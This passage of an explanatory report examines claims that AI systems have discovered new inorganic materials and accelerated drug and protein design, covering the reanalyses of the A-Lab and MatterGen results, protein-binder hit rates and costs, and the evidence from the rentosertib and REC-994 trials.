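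A good match shows only that a structure is compatible with the data. To claim a new compound, a chemist also has to rule out known substances that could have formed from the same ingredients. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked all 43 claimed products for such substances, including two that people had made by regrinding and reheating the A-Lab's samples. In seven, the target was less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one fault in the analysis of 35 of the other 36.

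| Fault | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The match was too poor to identify the product | 18 |
| The structure used for the match was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted order, and a disordered version was known | 24 |
| The identification was right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two made with human help, has two of these faults. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern lacks that peak and looks like that of magnesium oxide with nickel scattered through it, a mixture chemists have studied for years. The width of the crystal's repeating unit indicates how much nickel it contains. The unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In the product it was 4.203, about 26% of the way from magnesium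 oxide to nickel oxide, so about a quarter of the metal atoms were nickel, as the recipe intended.

In other cases, X-rays couldn't have shown whether the product was a new compound or a known one. Five of the products were oxides of lead, antimony and a further metal, and chemists had reported a disordered version of each in the 1980s. One contained tin, which is next to antimony in the periodic table and scatters X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered crystals have practically the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues chose the known compound as the simpler explanation.

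They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive. Their conclusion that the A-Lab had made nothing new is based mostly on the lack of evidence for order, and better data would not provide that evidence for pairs of elements like tin and antimony.

### The correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, told Nature that the laboratory had made the materials it claimed to have made. He added that researchers who compare predictions with experiments usually count a disordered version of a predicted crystal as a success.

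In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in the journal. They wrote that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 products and called four inconclusive. They also dropped one target that had been included in the software's training data by mistake. The count fell from 41 of 58 (71%) to 36 of 57 (63%), and the paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. In the corrected text, they acknowledge that earlier researchers had reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

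The two sides still disagree about how good some of the matches were. Szymanski and colleagues say they could explain each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target, while Leeman and colleagues thought half of the original matches were meaningless. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. If the recipe for a predicted ordered crystal yields its known disordered relative, the A-Lab team counts that as a success and Leeman's group does not.

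The corrected figure is good evidence that a robot can find a recipe for a compound it has no instructions for. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of automated laboratories, interprets it the same way. But the figure gives little information about how often the predicted ordered crystals exist, and it no longer supports any claim about the discovery of new materials.

### MatterGen's test compound

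Microsoft's MatterGen starts with a random arrangement of atoms and repeatedly adjusts their positions, their elements and the size of the repeating unit until it has a plausible crystal. A user can ask for a particular property. In January 2025 Microsoft announced in *MatterGen* that a team in Shenzhen had made a "novel material", TaCr₂O₆, which the model had designed to have a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. The team measured 169. Microsoft's one caveat was that tantalum and chromium were mixed in the sample instead of occupying separate positions, as the model had predicted.

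Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound was already known. In 1971, chemists reported a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and its structure was solved a year later. Its atoms have the same arrangement as those in Microsoft's sample, and the dimensions of the repeating unit agree to within 0.6%. The 1971 compound was in the collection that MatterGen's developers used to check whether predictions were new.

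The known compound has one chromium atom for each tantalum atom, and Microsoft's was supposed to have two. Juelsholt therefore refitted the published X-ray pattern. The original fit treated the atoms as motionless, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. With realistic vibrations, he found that 57% of the compound's metal atoms were chromium, closer to the known compound's 50% than to the intended 67%. The rest of the chromium was in an impurity that made up about 10% of the sample, compared with 2% in the original fit. He warns that his own figure could also be inaccurate because Microsoft's team did not describe the instrument.

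Nobody had reported the exact 1:2 composition before, so Microsoft could still call the prediction new in a narrow sense. But tantalum and chromium can mix in this structure over a continuous range of proportions, so counting each ratio as a discovery would allow an unlimited number of discoveries. A new ratio would be useful if it performed better, but the compound from 1971 resists compression more strongly, at 181 gigapascals. On Juelsholt's evidence, the sample was not the predicted crystal and probably didn't have the predicted composition either. Among the other MatterGen compounds made public, he could identify only some iron-based oxides as known, and MatterGen's developers had already flagged those as probably disordered.

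### How many predictions work in the laboratory

In the most careful recent test, Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and compared how well ordered and disordered structures explained each X-ray pattern.

| Result | Targets |
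|---|---|
| A structure predicted to be stable | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other substances | 11 |
| Not identified | 4 |

Three of the eight ordered compounds were already in the literature. Three of the 34 predictions (9%) led to a new material by the researchers' strictest standard, an ordered compound with a composition nobody had reported. The true number could be slightly higher, because X-rays could not distinguish order from disorder in three of the ten disordered cases.

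Di Gianluca and colleagues review earlier tests, which had very different results. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all previously unreported. They stayed within a single family that chemists understand well, and their purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull. Narayan and colleagues made none of their 15 predicted sulfides and selenides. Prein and colleagues made seven of 16, but six of the seven were already known.

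Montoya and colleagues looked for predicted oxides in six combinations of elements and found new compounds in only one. Helix (2026) presents the new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen, as a complete discovery from prediction to experiment. But according to Di Gianluca and colleagues, the crystal wasn't what the calculations had predicted. The failed prediction still led the chemists to something new, so counting only correct predictions would undervalue the experiment.

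These rates depend so much on which compounds people chose and what they counted that none applies to GNoME's 380,000.

### Better filters

Di Gianluca and colleagues also looked for ways the failures could have been predicted. They used a model that estimates from the chemical formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. None of the 14 targets with a probability of disorder above 50% formed. They also calculated whether the atoms would return to their places after a small push. For eight targets, every structure below the hull failed this test, and none of those eight formed.

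Eleven targets had a low risk of disorder, passed the push test and were below the hull in one particular database. Eight of them formed, and none of the other 23 did. Selecting targets by all three criteria would therefore have raised the share that formed from 24% to 73% without excluding any that formed. But the researchers derived this combination from the same 34 results, so it will probably do less well on new compounds.

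If Margraf's estimate is right and only 16–20% of GNoME's stable compounds are ordered, a filter like this would let one laboratory at the A-Lab's pace try the ordered ones in about 50 to 60 years, instead of 305 years for all of them. It would also discard disordered compounds that might be useful, as Margraf warns.

The hull can be an unreliable filter. Of the 31 Florida targets listed in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another. One reason is that stability depends on a small difference between large energies, so a model can predict energies quite accurately and still misjudge whether a crystal is stable. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on how well they identify stable crystals as well as how accurately they predict energies.

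Disorder is harder to account for. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) describes a filter that predicts which GNoME structures chemists could make, but it can't handle compounds in which elements share positions. *DMFlow* (2026) presents a model that generates disordered crystals directly. That would let a program compare a proposed compound with related disordered compounds before anyone tries to make it.

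### What one sample takes

Ceder said in Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* that making a new compound by hand takes two weeks with luck, but that it's "sometimes six months in the lab and you're nowhere". Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) says the A-Lab, which automates this work, can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person.

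Even so, each sample takes most of a day. Mixing the powders takes the robots nine minutes and the X-ray scan takes eight, but heating takes about seven hours for a recipe at 1,000 °C, and then the sample has to cool. With four furnaces that each held eight samples, the A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Only 30% of the recipes produced their target, and each of the 36 confirmed compounds took about ten experiments and 11 hours of the laboratory's time. Szymanski and colleagues don't give a price per sample.

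The four-hour hold at full temperature was a compromise, and the team says longer heating would have given purer products. The Florida group melted each sample in a few minutes at most, but then kept some at 1,000 °C for a week. Ingredients can also be expensive. All three new compounds made in Florida contain platinum, which the A-Lab had excluded as too rare.

Several companies are building automated laboratories. Cubuk left DeepMind to found one of them, Periodic Labs. A forum essay, *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, also names Lila Sciences and a DeepMind laboratory in London. Its writer doubts, based on their job advertisements, that the companies are hiring enough people to do experiments.

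The A-Lab's mistakes arose in the analysis of finished samples, so more furnaces alone would not prevent them. Software can help if it compares rival explanations of a diffraction pattern, as *Dara* (2025) is designed to do. In Florida, Claude ran many of the refinements and helped search the literature, and the researchers checked its work and made the final choice of structure for each sample.

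They still missed the earlier papers on all three of their known compounds until a second, more thorough search, which they did after choosing the targets. The Materials Project listed one target, YSnCu, as theoretical, although the main collection of measured crystals already contained it.

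## Drug candidates and designed proteins: checks that take years

A laboratory can find out within weeks whether a newly designed protein binds to its target, but finding out whether a drug helps patients takes years. AI has made designing new molecules much faster, so more of them now enter a series of tests that takes nearly as long as before.

### From a binding test to approval

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. The table lists the usual tests in order. Its first row draws on the protein tests described below. The other figures are Paul and colleagues' estimates of industry averages from *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), so today's costs are higher.

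| Stage | What it can show | Usual time | Cost per candidate | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding test | Whether the molecule attaches to its target | Weeks | About $100 | From none to 80%, depending on the target |
| Refinement, with tests in cells and animals | Whether it has the intended effect outside people | 3.5 years | $12.5 million | 64% |
| Formal safety studies, mostly in animals | Which doses are safe enough to try in people | 1 year | $5 million | 69% |
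| Phase 1, usually in healthy volunteers | Whether people tolerate it and how long it stays in the body | 1.5 years | $15 million | 54% |
| Phase 2, in dozens to hundreds of patients | First signs of benefit, and the best dose | 2.5 years | $40 million | 34% |
| Phase 3, in hundreds to thousands of patients | Whether it works, and the commoner side effects | 2.5 years | $150 million | 70% |
| Review by a regulator | Whether the evidence justifies selling it | 1.5 years | $40 million | 91% |

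Multiplying the last four shares gives a drug entering phase 1 about a 12% chance of reaching the market. The trade group BIO later estimated that chance at about 8% for 2011 to 2020, with only 29% of drugs passing phase 2. Phase 2 eliminates the largest share because it is usually the first test in patients of whether the biological idea behind the drug is right.

Finding and refining a molecule takes 4.5 of the 13.5 years in these estimates. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, says in *AI Meets IPF* that it takes 13 months on average to go from starting a project to having a molecule ready for formal safety studies, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. Replacing the 4.5 years with 13 months would shorten the process to about ten years. The remaining stages have to follow one another, since doctors can't responsibly give a drug to hundreds of patients before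 knowing that a few dozen people tolerate it.

The savings in money are similar. By Paul and colleagues' figures, each approved drug costs about $870 million, including the cost of failed candidates. About $220 million of that goes on finding and refining molecules, so if design were free, companies would save about a quarter of the total. But if they used free design to send twice as many candidates into phase 1, and pass rates stayed the same, they would need twice as many volunteers, patients and trial doctors.

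### GPT-6's protein binders

AI has made the most difference in the first row of the table. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. A partner company, Onava, made and tested the proteins. In the main test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five target proteins that drug developers already study.

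Of the 322 designs tested, 35 bound, a hit rate of 10.9%. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), gives the hits for each target.

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

More than half of the hits came from one of the five targets, so choosing a different five could easily have given a much higher or lower hit rate.

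The 10.9% rate also depended on models other than GPT-6.2. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, then specialised biology models supplied amino-acid sequences that should fold into them and selected the candidates to test. The rate covers only designs that passed this selection. 凤凰网 compares it with the 19% that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, originally reported, but that figure was not for the same five targets.

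A second experiment gave much higher rates. The models redesigned the three loops that each of six small antibodies uses to hold on to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. They also redesigned 272 fragments of five antibody drugs, and 179 (66%) still bound. These tasks started from proteins known to bind, so the 70% isn't a success rate for new drugs.

### What counts as binding

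OpenAI describes its results as "evidence of binding", a modest claim, because a protein can bind too weakly to be useful as a drug, or bind indiscriminately. Even deciding whether a protein binds takes some judgement, as a larger experiment at Anthropic shows.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two Claude models a 16,000-word set of instructions and let them run specialised open-source design programs for one or two days at a time. Outside laboratories Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience made and tested the designs. The tests produced usable results for 1,320 designs against 15 targets, and 354 of those designs (27%) bound their targets.

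Adaptyv fixed each design to a sensor and washed the target over it at five increasing concentrations. Molecules that stick change the way the sensor reflects light. For a design to count as a binder, the signal had to grow with the concentration, curve as the surface filled up, and generally fall again once the target was washed away. A sudden square step in the signal usually means only that the liquid changed. Twist also tested some designs against an unrelated protein, to catch those that stick to anything.

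Two laboratories, Adaptyv and Twist, independently tested 1,235 of the designs and agreed on 89% of them. One design failed to form at Adaptyv but bound well at Twist. Shanehsazzadeh combined the two sets of results using a rule written after both had arrived, which could have favoured Claude. Using Adaptyv's results alone would have given 336 binders instead of 354.

The 354 binders varied more than a thousandfold in strength, which a hit rate alone doesn't show. Chemists measure binding strength by the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied, so a lower number means stronger binding. That concentration was below 100 nanomolar for 194 of the binders, including 42 below 1 nanomolar, and a few thousand nanomolar for the weakest.

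### What one hit costs

The laboratory cost per hit is the price of a test divided by the hit rate. Adaptyv Bio's *Let your users test protein designs in a real lab* includes an example order priced at $99 for each design plus $17.49 for materials, or about $116. The table uses that price for both companies' results, although OpenAI used a different laboratory and may have paid a different price.

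| Designs | Hit rate | Laboratory cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, five targets | 10.9% | $1,070 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, many targets in one session | 22.6% | $515 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, many targets in one session | 26.7% | $436 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% | $332 |

The last row is the cheapest only if computing costs are left out. A session on one target had a budget of $10,000 for 30 designs, while a session on 14 targets had $50,000 for 420. If Mythos Preview spent its full budget, each hit cost about $1,280 in the single-target sessions and $880 in the shared one. On those figures, the single-target sessions had a higher hit rate but cost more per binder, though the extra cost might be worth paying for a difficult target.

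Claude ranked its designs mainly by how confidently three programs predicted that each would bind to its target. The top-ranked designs bound 49% of the time, compared with 28% for all the designs in the same rankings. Someone who needed only one binder could have tested the top five designs for about $580 and would have succeeded in 27 of 41 cases.

The scores were much worse at predicting when every design for a target would fail. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound to it, yet their median score was at least 0.68, barely below the median of 0.72 for VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 designs bound.

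Twist Bioscience's *For AI/ML teams in drug discovery* promises results in as few as 15 days. But Biohub, a research organisation whose model had hit rates of 36–88% for small binders, says that developing a single binder to the point of formal safety studies typically takes three to four years. Researchers still have to find out whether attaching to the target does any good, whether the protein also attaches elsewhere, and whether it survives in the body. They also need animals in which the protein can work. Of the 233 Claude binders tested against the mouse version of their target, 103 didn't bind it, so testing those in ordinary mice would reveal little about their effect.

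### Rentosertib: 18 months to design, years to test

Insilico's rentosertib is the best-known test of whether AI can find both a drug target and a molecule that acts on it. Rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs.

The company's software picked the target, an enzyme called TNIK that helps switch on the cells that make scar tissue. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes how the software's models learned from patients' genetic and chemical data and from scientific texts. In training, they predicted the targets of interest from data that stopped at a fixed date. Filters then kept the kinases, a family of enzymes, and favoured targets that a small molecule could block and that were new enough to patent. The last criterion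 shows that companies don't choose candidates only by their chance of helping patients. A novel target is worth more if it works, but fewer people have tested the biology behind it.

A second system generated molecules to fit a particular pocket in TNIK. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety studies took about 18 months. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* puts the cost of this work at about $150,000 but warns that the figure comes from the industry. The drug then passed a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

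*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients in China to four groups of 17 or 18. One group took a placebo and the others took the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, all for 12 weeks on top of their usual treatment. The trial mainly tested safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that patients tolerated the drug, with some cases of liver trouble, diarrhoea and low potassium.

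Attention went to a secondary result, the change in forced vital capacity. This is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, and it normally falls as the disease advances. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

### Why 71 patients cannot settle the question

Each group is so small that a few unusual patients can change its average substantially. Xu and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. These figures imply a difference of 119 millilitres between the groups, with an interval from roughly −10 to 250. The trial is therefore compatible with a very large benefit and, just barely, with no benefit.

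The headline figure also comes from the best of the three groups on the drug. If rentosertib had no effect, the three groups' averages would still differ by chance, and the highest would exceed the placebo group's by about 35 millilitres on average. The group on 30 mg twice a day took the same daily total as the best group, so any large difference between the two would need an explanation.

Twelve weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a trial of another drug, American patients on placebo lost 258 millilitres of lung capacity in a year, or about 60 every 12 weeks at a steady rate. The placebo group in Insilico's trial lost a third as much in its 12 weeks, perhaps by luck. The nerandomilast trial had 1,177 patients, and even among its 196 Americans, the confidence interval for the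 higher dose's benefit ran from 34 to 230 millilitres.

AJMC, a medical news outlet, reports that the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", although patients on 60 mg once a day reported coughing less. Xu's team called for longer trials with more patients from around the world.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of rentosertib's phase 3 trial on 7 July and reported on 9 September that the first patient had taken a dose. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* describes a placebo-controlled trial of 320 patients over 52 weeks, led by doctors in China. The main measure is how fast forced vital capacity declines over the year, according to Respiratory Therapy.

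If half of the 320 patients take the placebo and their results vary as much as those of the Americans in the nerandomilast trial, the margin of error will be about 60 millilitres either way. A trial of this size should detect a benefit of 119 millilitres, but it could miss a benefit half that large.

Most of the wait will be spent enrolling patients. *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* dates the 12-week trial from April 2023 to August 2024, so most of those 16 months went to finding 71 people and starting their treatment. Enrolling 320 at the same pace would take nearly five years. Adding hospitals can speed this up, but even if all 320 had started on the first day, treatment would not end until September 2027.

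### REC-994 and misleading early signs

REC-994, another AI-derived drug, shows how longer follow-up can change an encouraging result. The American company Recursion developed it for cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain that can cause seizures and strokes. The researchers who founded the company had used software to compare microscope images of diseased cells treated with about 2,000 existing compounds, and picked this molecule from among them.

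Recursion tested two doses of REC-994 against a placebo in 62 patients for a year. In September 2024 it announced that the drug had met the trial's main goal of safety, and that brain scans suggested the lesions were shrinking in patients on the higher dose. Neither the patients nor their doctors had noticed an improvement by then. Patients could keep taking the drug after the first year, but the longer-term data did not confirm the trend in the scans or show any benefit in daily life. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

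Both early results relied on a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. A scan or a breathing test produces a result sooner than counting strokes or deaths, but a drug can improve the surrogate without helping patients, and can even harm them. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent sudden death. When a trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

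In September 2026 Insilico announced results for rentosertib on a more ambitious surrogate, saying that six "ageing clocks" showed the drug reversing patients' biological age in the phase 2a trial. An ageing clock is a formula that estimates age from measurements such as the proteins in blood. The six results aren't independent, because they come from the same few patients, and a younger reading doesn't show that anyone will live longer.

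### How often AI-derived drugs succeed

The most quoted success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), which covers trials up to the end of 2023. By then, AI-focused companies and their partners had put 75 molecules into human trials, and 67 were still being tested.

| Phase | AI-derived drugs that finished | Passed | 95% interval for the true rate |
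|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 (88%) | 68–97% |
| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 12–74% |

The phase 1 rate is well above the industry's usual 50% or so. This fits the idea that AI helps chemists avoid molecules that are toxic or that the body handles badly, but some of the drugs were old molecules being tried for new uses, so their safety in people was already partly known. The phase 2 rate is close to the industry average, and ten drugs are too few to show whether there was a real improvement. The figures are three years old, so they predate the failure of REC-994 and the published result for rentosertib.

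Any such count depends on what "AI-discovered" means. Jayatunga and colleagues counted drugs for which AI had chosen only the target, drugs it had designed, and existing drugs it had matched to a new disease. They looked only at companies built around AI, so they left out molecules that large drug makers had found with similar software.

Which AI-discovered drug came first also depends on the definition of AI discovery. In 2025 Insilico wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing. Late that year the Japanese company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. The companies that designed it had combined machine learning with physics-based simulations of how molecules bind. If that counts as AI discovery, an AI-derived drug has passed phase 3. Insilico calls its own phase 3 trial the world's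 first, but only for *generative* AI, which creates new molecules instead of scoring existing ones.

### Whether AI can speed up the checks themselves

AI developers can reply that AI could speed up the slow stages by improving the tests as well as the designs. This is already partly true for laboratory work. Adaptyv takes orders directly from software, and Claude's designs went from a list of target names to a ranked order in one or two days. But this saves time at the start of the process, where the least time could still be saved.

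Better prediction of side effects could remove the need for some animal studies. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal testing for many antibody drugs in favour of computer models and tests on human cells. The plan is not evidence that the models are accurate enough. The high pass rate in phase 1 is more encouraging, with the reservations above. But formal safety studies take about one of the nine years that follow a molecule's design, so abolishing them would still leave about eight.

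AI can also make trials smaller. A model trained on past patients predicts how each participant would do without the drug, and statisticians use the predictions to remove some of the random variation. If the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is *r*, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction of about *r*². With a correlation of 0.5, a trial could enroll 240 patients instead of 320. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022. At the pace of Insilico's phase 2a trial, recruiting 80 fewer people would save more than a year, but each patient would still need 52 weeks of treatment.

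The largest saving would come from choosing drugs that are more likely to work. If AI raised the share that pass phase 2 from 34% to 50%, the cost per approved drug in Paul and colleagues' figures would fall from about $870 million to $680 million, nearly as much as free design would save. Fewer patients would also spend months on drugs that don't help them. Four successes out of ten can't show whether AI has achieved this, and finding out requires waiting for more phase 2 trials to finish.
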